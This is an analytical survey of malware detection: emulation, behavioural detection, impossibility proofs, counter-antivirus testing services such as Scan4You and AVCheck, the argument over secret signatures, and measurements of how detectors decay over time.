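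Another solution was to trace what the virus did. ACG, a metamorphic DOS virus, changed its instructions from copy to copy, but one group of variants always passed the same values to DOS when making a certain request. An emulator that watched for several such requests could recognize the virus. Even so, most products occasionally missed ACG in regular tests by the magazine Virus Bulletin.

These methods made emulation's speed problem worse. Ször and Ferrie estimated that adding detection for a single virus that existed only in research collections could slow scanning by 5–15%. If a scanner could not add the necessary code through its database, customers might wait weeks or months for a new version of the product. In *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, Perriot proposed borrowing techniques from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Compilers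 simplify code to make it faster, and a scanner could similarly remove variations that do not affect what a virus does.

### Detecting behaviour without a signature

Tracing ACG's requests still required knowledge of ACG. Behavioural detection instead looks for actions typical of malware in general, so it can catch a virus that no researcher has seen. *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks*, for example, describes Nemu, a system that runs incoming network data in an emulator and looks for patterns in how attack code behaves, without needing a signature for a specific attack.

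Viruses are hard to detect by their behavior because harmless programs do many of the same things. Cohen (1987) observed in *Computer Viruses*, the first formal account of the subject, that a virus uses the same system services as any other program. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. By this definition, even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus.

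He suggested looking for events that are rare in normal use and reporting them when they exceed a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep a virus below it, but the virus then has to spread more slowly, which can limit the damage even if it is never detected.

Antivirus software can also check whether files have changed. Polymorphism does not affect this method, because any infection alters the file. However, the method requires a clean copy for comparison, so it can't be used to check new software from an unknown source. Legitimate updates also change files. Ször and Ferrie note that neither this method nor behaviour blocking became as popular as scanners.

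### What the impossibility proofs establish

Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus without error. The argument, which Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already given in two sentences, is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a detector D always answers correctly whether a program is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program P that runs D on P itself. P infects other programs if D answers "not a virus", and does nothing if D answers "virus".
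3. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing, so D is wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs, so D is wrong again.

Therefore, no such D can exist. Cohen extended the result to detecting viruses by their behaviour and to deciding whether two variants of a virus are equivalent.

The proof rules out only a detector D that is right about every possible program. It does not establish how many mistakes a detector must make, or whether they matter. If a scanner flagged P, P would do nothing, so the flag would technically be a false positive, but hardly any user would miss the program. The proof therefore allows for a detector that makes very few mistakes on the files people actually have.

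Cohen also wrote that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected", since someone can write a detector for any particular virus. Dave Chess and Steve White of IBM later qualified this claim by describing a virus whose variants no detector can identify without error, though a detector that allows false positives could still flag them. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) distinguishes this from Cohen's result that every detector gets some program wrong.

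Virus writers also took an interest in the subject. Ferrie and Ször (2001), in *Zmist Opportunities*, report that Chess and White presented their findings at a conference in 2000. Early the next year, the virus writer Zombie published a magazine containing an article called "Undetectable Virus Technology", though the timing does not prove that the talk prompted the article.

These results allow programs of any length, but Spinellis proved that even viruses of limited length can be hard to identify. His proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is true when A is false and B is true. A formula with 30 variables has over a billion combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

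Spinellis imagined a virus that carries a logical formula, tries one combination of true and false values for its variables in each generation, and passes on a record of whether any has worked. To tell whether a file that records a success could descend from the original virus, a detector must know whether the formula has a solution. A fast detector that never made a mistake would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. But a detector could flag every file of this form, whatever its formula. Spinellis notes that this would be fast and that users would probably tolerate the false positives.

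Song, Locasto and colleagues reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion by experiment in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007). Shellcode is a short piece of code that an attacker inserts into a running program. The researchers searched for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby memory, as a decryption routine does. After several weeks they had found about two million, with no sign that the supply was running out. The byte values were spread too evenly to give a detector a clear statistical profile. They concluded that modelling malicious code leads to an endless arms race and that modelling normal content may be safer.

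This is evidence against relying on appearance alone, but not proof. Two million is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁴ possible ten-byte sequences, and the researchers acknowledge that working decryption routines must meet stricter requirements than the sequences they collected. They also identified those sequences by running them in an emulator and observing their behaviour, so the variety that defeats signatures does not necessarily defeat behavioural detection. A model of normal content would also need updates, because normal content changes.

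Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several more problems in malware analysis that no program can solve in every case, including whether a program will unpack hidden code and whether it has behaviour that only certain conditions trigger. In these situations, it was hard to tell when an emulator should stop. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues that such results should lead researchers to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

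How well a detector works in practice depends partly on which side can respond last. Cohen notes that someone can write a detector for any particular virus, and that a virus writer can get past any particular detector. The proofs do not cover the time or resources each response takes. With emulation, an antivirus researcher could sometimes respond within minutes to an engine that had taken months to write, but a virus writer who could test new versions against current scanners before release had the advantage until the next update.

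## Secret signatures and the services that test malware against them

Virus writers could test new versions against current scanners because anyone can buy one. Antivirus companies seldom know which customers are trying to evade detection, so they cannot keep the scanner from them and can only hide how it classifies files.

### What vendors hide

The oldest precaution is to encrypt the signature file that comes with the product, because an evader who could read it would know which bytes to change. But the scanner has to decrypt the signatures on a computer the evader controls before it can search for them, a weakness that encrypted viruses share. Encryption therefore makes signatures slower to extract, but probably doesn't stop a skilled evader with enough time.

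Vendors also keep their more general rules secret. SpamAssassin publishes the score for each of its tests, so a spammer can add up a message's points before sending it. A commercial antivirus product typically gives only a verdict and perhaps a name for the malware, so the evader has to guess what triggered it. But the evader can still change something and scan again. Lowd and Meek's spam experiments showed that an evader who can get enough verdicts can find a disguise from them alone.

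A vendor can go further and keep its rules or classifier on its own servers. The customer's computer sends a web address, a file's fingerprint or sometimes the whole file, and the server returns a verdict. The evader never has a copy of the detector to take apart. The vendor also gets a record of every test, including its time and source network address.

Checks against a vendor's server don't work offline, take time, and reveal to the vendor what its customers download and visit. Products therefore usually have a local engine as well, which an evader can test in private by blocking the product's connection to the vendor. This test is incomplete because the server might recognize a file that the local engine misses, but the vendor can see a test that includes the server.

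### What Scan4You sold

Some evaders pay others to do the testing. A counter-antivirus service scans a customer's file with many antivirus products and promises not to tell their makers. One of the largest was Scan4You, which two men ran from Latvia from 2009 until their arrest in 2017. The antivirus company Trend Micro watched the service for years. Its report, *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, lists prices of $0.15 for a single scan with more than 35 products and $30 a month for a subscription of 100,000 scans.

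At these prices, customers could afford to guess repeatedly. Suppose each altered version of a file has a 90% chance of escaping any one product, and the 35 products err independently. The chance of escaping all of them is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, so a customer needs about 40 attempts on average. Those attempts cost $6 as single scans, or just over one cent's worth of a subscription. The 90% is invented and real products do not err independently, but even a thousand times as many attempts would fit within one month's subscription.

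Customers could have used VirusTotal for free, but it shares samples with antivirus companies, so a file that escaped every product in the test might soon have a signature. heise online's *Operation Endgame* reports that customers of a later service also paid for discretion, because VirusTotal stores every file it receives.

Scan4You was harder to run than to use, because its operators had to maintain about 40 antivirus products on many virtual machines, keep each one updated and stop it from reporting to its maker. Trend Micro estimates that the service took in about $15,000 a month in 2013, and that this may have doubled or tripled later. That increase is doubtful, because Trend Micro's own data shows that customers' checks of web addresses declined from late 2013 until about April 2016. Even the higher estimate is much less than criminals could earn from online banking fraud. Smaller services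 resold Scan4You's scans, some of them to Spanish or German speakers.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Scan4you had at least thousands of users. One used it to test malware that was later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from American shops, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. The developer built Scan4you into Citadel so that buyers could scan their malware without visiting the Scan4you website.

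The court that sentenced the operator, Ruslans Bondars, in 2018 found a total loss of $20.5 billion. That figure doesn't measure how much the testing contributed, since some of the malware would have done damage anyway.

Bondars maintained that he had built a legitimate service, and people can have honest reasons for wanting a private scan, such as when the file is a confidential document. In *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, the appeals court opinion that upheld the conviction, Diaz (2020) pointed out that Bondars and his partner had advertised on hacking forums, promoted other malware products on their site, and used the service to develop their own malware. Diaz called anonymity the service's key feature.

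### The tests that Trend Micro could see

Scan4You did not keep its promise of anonymity when it checked web addresses. Its customers planned to spread malware or control infected computers from these addresses, and wanted to know whether antivirus companies had already blocked them. In April 2012, Scan4You announced that it could check addresses with Trend Micro's product. Trend Micro kept its ratings of web addresses on its own servers, so it received every one of these checks.

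That summer, Trend Micro's researchers were studying g01pack, a kit that criminals used to infect website visitors' computers. They noticed that computers at a Latvian internet provider were querying g01pack's newest addresses only minutes before attackers began to use them. The same computers queried many other malicious addresses, some of which Trend Micro had never seen, and repeatedly queried a test address containing Scan4You's name.

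Trend Micro logged these requests for almost five years. It reports in *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* that customers usually checked an address just before starting a campaign, and that in many cases the request let it block the address before they used it, even though the test had come back clean. Trend Micro has not said how many addresses it blocked this way, or how many attacks went ahead anyway.

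The vendor learned much less about files, because Scan4You usually stopped the product from reporting them, and file data reached the company only for limited periods. The customers, vendor and service were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from where the detector ran. This is good evidence that server-side detection makes testing visible to the vendor, though it comes from a vendor that benefits from saying so.

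If a vendor uses this kind of early warning to block every address within minutes of a test, customers may notice the pattern and stop testing. Scan4You's operators apparently never reacted, although Trend Micro thinks they should have known what they were sending. A competitor, VirusCheckMate, warned its users that vendors would receive their address checks. Its traffic still grew significantly in 2015, so some customers seem to have wanted full results even if vendors could see their checks.

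Scan4You's traffic stopped in May 2017. Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, but saw no significant growth there and concluded that most of them had given up public testing services. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because Trend Micro could count only address checks that reached its own servers and would have missed customers who switched to private file scans. Its published comparison also covers only the first weeks after the shutdown. Experienced groups also had their own testing systems. Rove Digital, an Estonian gang that made money from fake clicks on advertisements, was running one by 2009.

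### AVCheck

Customers also had at least one other service they could use. On 27 May 2025, authorities in the United States, the Netherlands and Finland shut down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls one of the world's largest counter-antivirus services. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used AVCheck and three related sites for more than a decade. If that is true of AVCheck itself, it was already open when Scan4You closed.

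AVCheck scanned files, domains and IP addresses without alerting antivirus companies. It called itself a "high-speed antivirus scantime checker", according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. "Scantime" usually refers to scanning a file before it runs, so a file that passes may still trigger behavioural detection once it starts.

The related sites offered crypting, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* defines as using software to make malware difficult for antivirus programs to detect. A customer could have a file altered, test it on AVCheck, and repeat the process if any product still flagged it. Crypting services in general cost $15 to $1,000, according to The Record.

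The authorities have published less about AVCheck's scale than about Scan4You's, and have not said how many customers AVCheck had or how many files it scanned. The best indication is that the FBI connected a related site, Cryptor.biz, to the ransomware group Ryuk and to at least 37 other investigations in 29 FBI field offices. Testing also seems to have influenced whom criminals attacked. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) explains that customers learned which products their malware could get past, and could therefore target organizations that used those products.

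AVCheck's customers had hidden their files from antivirus companies, but SecurityWeek reports that the authorities seized AVCheck's database, which contained email addresses and other data linking use of the service to known ransomware groups. The Dutch police also put up a fake login page to confront and warn users. In January 2026, they arrested a 33-year-old Dutchman on suspicion of running the service.

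### Early versions in public sandboxes

Some malware authors test their programs on public services instead of paying for private ones. In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015) looked for malware under development among 32 million files that people had submitted to a public sandbox, an isolated system that runs a suspicious program and records what it does. In one case, somebody compiled three versions of a program within 15 minutes and submitted each less than a minute after compiling it. The program was apparently meant to recognize that it was running in a sandbox, and its author was using the sandbox to test whether this worked.

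To find such cases automatically, the researchers first discarded files from bulk submitters, files already known to Symantec or VirusTotal, and packed files, whose contents are compressed or encrypted. This left 121,000 files. They grouped files that were at least 70% similar and had arrived within about a week of each other, which produced 5,972 groups. A classifier trained on 157 examples picked out 3,038 groups that looked like successive versions of one program. Of these, 1,474 were malicious.

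Malware in these groups went undetected for an average of 135 days. This average does not show how long new malware normally escapes detection, because the researchers deliberately selected files that nobody had recognized when they arrived. A malware author may also spend part of the 135 days finishing the program before using it on anyone.

Graziano and colleagues also found that files from well-known attacks had reached the sandbox before anyone publicly disclosed the attacks. The gap was one month for Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and 44 months for the spying tool Regin. The median for the twelve campaigns they list was 13 months. Graziano later warned in a post on Cisco's blog against reading these gaps as detection times. Companies usually detected the threats within hours, but mislabelled the files and did not connect them to the campaigns. Some of the files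 may also have come from victims rather than the attackers.

The study used old submissions, so it shows that early warning was possible, not that anyone received it. A sandbox operator who ran the same method on new submissions would have to act on uncertain leads, since about half of the flagged groups were not known to be malicious. Careful malware authors could evade the method by packing their files. They could also submit a small program that only gathers information about the sandbox, which defenders would then have to link to the finished malware.

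Researchers now treat this testing as an ordinary part of malware development. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that developers often submit early versions to public tools such as VirusTotal and revise them until nothing detects them. The paper lists this as one reason why classifiers trained only once get worse over time. It is uncertain how common the practice is, because researchers can count only the developers who test in public, and those who most want to stay hidden have good reason to avoid public tools.

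### The argument over secrecy

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A malware detector has no good equivalent of a key. Replacing a key takes almost no effort and makes everything the enemy knew about the old one useless, while a new signature requires a specimen and some analysis and covers only that piece of malware. Telling an evader how a detector works therefore gives away more than publishing the design of a good cipher does.

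Publication has benefits that vendors of closed products give up, though. Guerra and colleagues could measure how SpamAssassin aged because its old releases and rules were public. Outsiders could also see why SpamAssassin's date rule began to penalize ordinary email in 2010. But openness had not prevented the mistake, even though anyone could have read the rule before it did harm.

Closed products can hide worse problems. In Skulason's account, one scanner's maker apparently added signatures for just the samples in a product review. Customers could not have discovered this from the signatures, which were secret, but testers could by running the scanner on new samples. Such tests require access to the product but not to its rules, and criminals already have that access. A vendor that forbids independent tests to preserve secrecy would therefore lose the benefit of those tests without stopping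 criminals from running their own.

When a scanner misses a virus or flags a harmless program, an outsider who can read its rules can find the fault and propose a correction. If the rules are secret, the outsider can only report the error and wait. The strongest argument for secrecy is that open rules would also help an evader who has no testing service, or who wants to know how to change a file without a long series of guesses.

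How much secrecy matters also depends on what the detector looks for. Saul and colleagues argue that malware writers can easily change how a file looks, but find it much harder to change what it does and still achieve their aim. If so, a vendor loses more when a byte signature leaks than when a good behavioural rule does. A ransomware writer who learns that a scanner flags programs that encrypt hundreds of documents still has to encrypt the documents to demand a ransom for them.

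### How long secrecy delays evasion

Anyone who could buy a scan from Scan4You or AVCheck could get past hidden signatures without extracting them. Secrecy delayed these customers by the time it took to alter a file and test it again. The sandbox submissions suggest that one round could take less than ten minutes, but they do not show how many rounds a typical malware author needed. At that pace, five rounds would take less than an hour. Doing 500 by hand would take several days, but Scan4You's programming interface made the work easy to automate.

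The spam filters described earlier also suggest that secrecy is not the main thing that makes a detector last. Spammers got past some of Hotmail's hidden techniques within a week, while the public SpamAssassin rule that Justin Mason followed was still useful after a year, probably because spammers had more to gain from testing their messages against Hotmail's filter. These are only two cases, though, and Mason chose his because it had lasted.

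Server-side detection also delays evasion by letting the vendor respond to the test. Trend Micro sometimes had only minutes between a customer's check and the attack. When it blocked the address in time, the customer had to find a new one and start again. Nobody has published how long this held up a campaign, or how often customers had a spare address ready.

No one appears to have measured how much longer a signature lasts because it is secret. The 135-day figure can't be used to work this out, because it has no comparison with malware whose authors could read the signatures. A vendor could find out by publishing a random half of its new signatures and comparing how long the published and secret ones kept catching new files. Some of its customers might be less well protected during the experiment, which may be why no vendor has reported one.

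## Malware detectors frozen in time and tested on later malware

There are better measurements of how well whole detectors work once their updates stop. Testers install an antivirus product, block its updates from a chosen date, and then use it to scan malware that first appeared after that date. The product can't have signatures written for those files, so it has to recognize them by their resemblance to older malware, suspicious traits or, in some tests, what they do when they run.

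Such tests date back to at least 2008, when WeLiveSecurity's *AV-Comparatives retrospective test and a word about false positives* described one in which 16 products got no updates after 4 August and were then tested on new samples that arrived up to the end of the month.

### Commercial products without updates

The testing organization AV-Comparatives (2012) froze a group of products on 16 August 2010 and tested them on malware from the next eight days. In its later tests, it also ran each sample that a product's scan had missed, to see whether the product's behavioural detection would stop it. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) froze 13 products on 7 March and used 1,200 widespread samples that had appeared shortly afterwards. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) froze 12 products on 3 March 2015 and used 1,463 samples. The table shows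 some of the products that took part in both years.

| Product | Malware stopped, 2014 | Malware stopped, 2015 | False alarms, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 98% | 99% | 9 |
| Kaspersky | 97% | 92% | 9 |
| ESET | 90% | 86% | 1 |
| F-Secure | 88% | 93% | 19 |
| Emsisoft | 85% | 76% | 16 |
| Lavasoft | 73% | 53% | 19 |
| Fortinet | 66% | 51% | 6 |

In 2015, the products stopped an average of 75% of the malware without updates, but results varied widely. One stopped nearly all of it, while the weakest, ThreatTrack's Vipre, stopped only 47%. Vipre also raised 50 false alarms, so the better products did not score higher simply by flagging files more readily.

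Some scores depend on how the testers counted warnings. Emsisoft blocked 777 of the 1,463 samples by itself and asked the user what to do about another 667. AV-Comparatives gave half credit for these. Emsisoft's score would range from 53% if users always chose wrongly to 99% if they always chose correctly.

Vendors objected that the tests left out their cloud services. AV-Comparatives called this a marketing excuse, because those services mostly list known malware. In 2014 it also found that some cloud-dependent products still missed a number of the samples several weeks later, even with their cloud features on, which is good evidence against the claim that the cloud would have caught everything. But most customers have an internet connection, so the scores are better evidence about the software on the customer's computer than about the whole service.

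AV-Comparatives measured each product only once after the freeze, so its results don't show how fast the product got worse. The magazine Virus Bulletin had a design that could show this. Hawes (2009) introduced it in *VB RAP testing*, using three sets of malware from the three weeks before a deadline and one set from the week after. He expected detection to fall slightly from the oldest set to the newest, then drop sharply after the deadline. The trial runs broadly followed this pattern, but with many exceptions, and he warned readers not to trust a single round of results.

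By 2017, the magazine was using four five-day periods. The averages below come from its individual scores for 28 products in August (on Windows 7) and 29 in December (on the first of two systems).

| When the malware appeared | August 2017 | December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 days before | 88% | 91% |
| 1–5 days before | 80% | 89% |
| 1–5 days after the freeze | 51% | 73% |
| 6–10 days after the freeze | 64% | 57% |

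In August, the products did worse on the first five days after the freeze than on the next five. Virus Bulletin (2017) attributes this to malware from the fourth day, which was especially hard to detect, probably because new or heavily modified families appeared around then. One day of unusually hard malware can therefore affect the results more than several more days without updates.

The December figures from Virus Bulletin (2017) show the expected steady decline, but the December table lists days 6–10 before days 1–5, unlike the August table. If the two headings were swapped by mistake, December had the same rebound as August.

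In the August test, products had an internet connection when they scanned the older malware but not when they scanned the newer malware. The fall from 80% to 51% at the freeze therefore combines the effects of losing updates and losing cloud lookups, and we cannot tell from these results how much each contributed.

Even with updates and an internet connection, the products detected a smaller share of files from the previous five days than of slightly older ones. Nearly all the products caught every file on the WildList, a checked list of malware known to be in circulation. A product can therefore score 100% on known malware and still miss a fifth of the malware that appeared in the past week.

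AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists no frozen test after 2015. The organization now tests updated products on somewhat older malware. For the September 2025 test, AV-Comparatives (2025) collected 9,995 samples and stopped at the beginning of August, which gave vendors some weeks to deal with them.

### A classifier from 2014 on the apps of 2015 to 2018

Tests lasting a few days or weeks are too short to show how a detector ages. Longer records come from academic classifiers, which researchers can train on old files and test on several years of newer ones.

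*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018, training classifiers on the apps from 2014 and testing them month by month on the remaining four years. The main classifier, Drebin, examines an app without running it and records features such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights, much like the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked. The researchers kept only the 10,000 features with the largest weights, out of more than two million possible features, which hardly changed the results.

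Kan and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no VirusTotal scanner flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out apps with one to three detections, about 9% of the collection they drew on. Excluding them makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real use, where a detector has to judge the doubtful apps too.

The researchers argue that a fair test must follow three rules:

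- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- The harmful and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. If the harmless apps are newer, a classifier can score well by recognizing functions that Android has only recently added.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malware. They chose 10%, since estimates for Android ranged from about 6% to 16%.

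Breaking the rules greatly raised Drebin's F1 score. With shuffled dates and 90% malware in both training and testing, the score was 0.98. With shuffled dates and 10% malware, it was 0.85. With 10% malware and the apps in date order, it was 0.47 over the whole test period.

A single figure for four years hides the decline, so Kan and colleagues also calculate a score for each month and define the area under time (AUT). If F(k) is the F1 score in month k and there are N months, then

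AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [F(k) + F(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

The AUT is the average height of the line that joins the monthly scores. If a detector scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 in four months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and the AUT is their mean, 1.6 / 3, or about 0.53. A detector that scored 1 every month would have an AUT of 1. But a detector that always scored 0.5 would have the same AUT as one that fell evenly from 1 to 0, so the length of the period matters a lot. The table gives the AUT for each year and for all four years together. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin.

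| Classifier trained on 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Over four years, Drebin and the neural network DeepDrebin performed almost equally. DeepDrebin did better in 2016 but worse in 2017. An earlier, shorter version of the study had suggested that neural networks lose performance more slowly.

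The decline was very uneven. Drebin's AUT barely changed over the first three quarters of 2015 (0.75, 0.74 and 0.74), then fell to 0.62 and, by early 2016, to 0.50. It was 0.31 in early 2017, rose to 0.55 by the third quarter of 2018, and dropped to 0.14 in the last quarter. A change that large looks more like the arrival of a big new group of malware, or a change in which apps reached the collection, than gradual ageing. Measuring Drebin only in its first nine months, or only in its last six, would have given a very misleading picture of how fast it decays.

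Drebin's performance declined mainly because it missed more malware. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, held steady for two years while its detection rate fell. Over the four years, it missed 13,251 malicious apps, roughly two-thirds of the total, and raised only 3,201 false alarms.

Kan and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no new data. They removed harmless apps from the 2014 training set until malware made up 55% of it, which made Drebin more likely to flag an app. Drebin then missed 2,842 fewer malicious apps but raised 8,852 more false alarms, about three for each extra detection. AUT rose from 0.61 to 0.64 over the first two years but only from 0.50 to 0.51 over all four, so the adjustment helps for a while but does not replace new examples.

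### Windows files over shorter periods

Kan and colleagues found much less decay outside Android. They trained a classifier on Windows programs from the first three months of 2017, and its AUT over the next 21 months was 0.80. A classifier for PDF files, trained on four weeks of data from 2012, had an AUT of 0.97 over the following ten weeks. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android. That may be right, but the PDF test was short, and Drebin would also have looked stable after ten weeks.

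The labels may also explain part of the difference. A Windows file counted as malicious only if at least 40 scanners flagged it, compared with four for an Android app. Files that 40 scanners agree on are probably easier to recognize. The Windows classifier's one clear drop, in January 2018, can be explained by the more elusive malware that the dataset's builders deliberately put into the 2018 part.

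Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a newer dataset, *EMBER2024*, from more than 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Most are Windows programs, and the rest are Android apps, Linux programs and PDF files. The researchers took the same number of files from each of 64 weeks, and half of the files were malicious. They trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 94.48% of the malware. In a test set of 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files, that means about 16,700 missed pieces of malware and 3,000 false alarms.

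Joyce and colleagues conclude that the features they use resist drift over short periods. This agrees with Drebin's results, which stayed flat for the first nine months, but it does not show that their classifier would still work after two years.

The researchers also built a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no scanner on VirusTotal detected at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each file when VirusTotal scanned it again a month or more later. The files come from all 64 weeks, including the training period, so they test the classifier on evasive malware rather than newer malware. Since the set has no harmless files, the researchers combined it with those from the ordinary test.

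| Malware in the test | Share of files that are malicious | ROC score | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Challenge set | 2% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

The ROC score is the chance that the classifier rates a random harmful file as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The precision-recall score is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Much of the fall in the precision-recall score, from nearly perfect to poor, comes from the change in the mix of files. The detector in the earlier example, which catches 90% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, would be right in 98.9% of its alarms in the ordinary test but only 65% with the challenge files.

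The ROC score, which does not depend on the mix of harmful and harmless files, also got worse. The classifier ranked a harmless file above a harmful one in about 3 of 1,000 pairs in the ordinary test and in about 46 of 1,000 with the challenge files, 15 times as often. So the challenge files are harder, but by less than the fall from 0.997 to 0.572 suggests.

Joyce and colleagues reasonably prefer the precision-recall score here. A ROC score includes mistakes at every threshold, even those too lenient for anyone to use. The two scores can also rank classifiers differently. On the Android files in the challenge set, a classifier trained only on Android apps had the higher ROC score (0.910 against 0.870), but a classifier trained on all file types had a far higher precision-recall score (0.764 against 0.237). There were only 256 such files, so a few harmless apps with very high suspicion scores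 could have caused this. The researchers report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate for the ordinary test, and that measure would be easier to interpret for the challenge set too.

### New malware and evasive malware

EMBER2024 also allows a rough comparison between malware that is merely new and malware that is hard to detect. The test set contains 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training data. When Joyce and colleagues combined these with the same 303,000 harmless files, the precision-recall score was 0.899. They describe this as a clear loss of performance, but less than 1% of the files were malicious, which would have lowered the score somewhat in any case. In the test with the challenge files, 2% were malicious, which should have made a high score easier to reach, but the score was only 0.572.

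The classifier therefore detected unfamiliar families better than files that had already got past every scanner. This suggests that evasiveness hurts a detector more than novelty does, at least within twelve weeks. The way both groups were selected weakens the comparison, though. Joyce and colleagues chose the challenge files because other detectors had missed them, and nobody knows how many were designed to avoid detection and how many escaped it by luck. The unfamiliar families also had to be common enough for antivirus companies to have named them.

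Drift is even harder to separate from deliberate evasion in the Android study. Drebin was a research system, so malware authors had little reason to test their apps against it, and its fall from 0.72 to 0.39 may be mostly due to drift. But authors who changed their apps to get past commercial scanners could easily have removed features that Drebin relied on.

Drebin's precision was steady in the first two years. If harmless apps had changed in ways that made Drebin misclassify them, it should have raised more false alarms. It mostly missed malware instead, so the important changes were probably in the malware. But malware also changes for ordinary reasons, such as a new version of Android or a more profitable kind of fraud, and the apps' dates do not show why it changed.

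Malware authors do test against commercial products. This may help explain why the products in Virus Bulletin's August test lost 29 percentage points within days while Drebin held steady for nine months, but those products also lost their internet connection and rely partly on signatures for particular files. None of these studies isolated the effect of evasion, which would require freezing two similar detectors on the same day, one that evaders could test against and one that they could not.

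Kan and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as a worst case of concept drift. If they are right, a detector that evaders study should decay faster than Drebin did, so Drebin's record probably understates how much updating that detector would need.

### How many labels a retrained classifier needs

Kan and colleagues then tested what regular retraining would have achieved. In one version, they retrained Drebin every month on all the new apps, with a correct label for each. In the versions that needed fewer labels, they got labels only for the apps whose scores fell closest to the line between harmful and harmless, where a label should improve the classifier most. This method is called uncertainty sampling.

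Kan and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by Miller and colleagues that an average company could label about 80 files a day by hand. The third column of the table converts the number of labels into working days at that rate.

| Apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Days of labelling per month | Drebin's AUT | DeepDrebin's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
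| 5% | 10,052 | 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 5.2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 13 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 52 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling the first 1% of apps, about 42 a month, gave Drebin nearly half of the improvement it got from labelling all of them. The returns then diminished quickly, and going from 25% to 100% took 151,000 more labels and raised the AUT by 0.03. The average company also could not label everything by hand, since a month's apps would take it 52 days.

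Even when retrained monthly with every label, Drebin averaged 0.79, below the 0.85 it scored when the researchers ignored dates. Monthly retraining leaves a detector up to a month out of date, and some of the malware that appears in that time will be unlike anything before it.

These percentages don't show how many labels a large vendor would need. Kan and colleagues used about 1% of the 22.6 million apps available to them. For a company that receives 500,000 malicious files a day, as Kaspersky reports, 1% is 5,000 a day, more than 60 times what Miller and colleagues thought an average company could label. Many of those files are variants of each other, so a vendor could presumably manage with a much smaller share, but Kan and colleagues did not test how the number of labels should grow with the number of files.

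Uncertainty sampling also misses malicious apps that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Their scores are far from the dividing line, so nobody is asked to label them. An evader who disguises an app thoroughly therefore avoids both the detector and the process meant to improve it. Checking a small random sample as well would catch some of these apps, but many of the labels would go to apps that really are harmless.

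Another option is to let the classifier abstain on doubtful apps. Kan and colleagues used a system called Transcendent, which compares each new app with the training examples and sets aside those that fit neither class well. This raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.54 without retraining, but it quarantined 29,391 apps over four years, and somebody would have had to examine them. The 10% version of uncertainty sampling selected fewer apps, 20,127, and achieved an AUT of 0.71. If analysts will examine the doubtful apps anyway, it makes much more sense to use their answers for retraining.

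### Waiting for a reliable label

The retraining experiments had the unrealistic advantage of correct labels from the start. According to Kan and colleagues, Miller's group found that antivirus products sometimes change their verdicts and that VirusTotal's results settle only after about a year. Kan and colleagues find this reassuring because their newest apps were from 2018, so the verdicts had had time to settle. But a company retraining a classifier in March 2016 could not have used verdicts from 2017. The scores of 0.63 and 0.79 were obtained with such later verdicts, so they are probably too high for anyone who relies on VirusTotal for labels.

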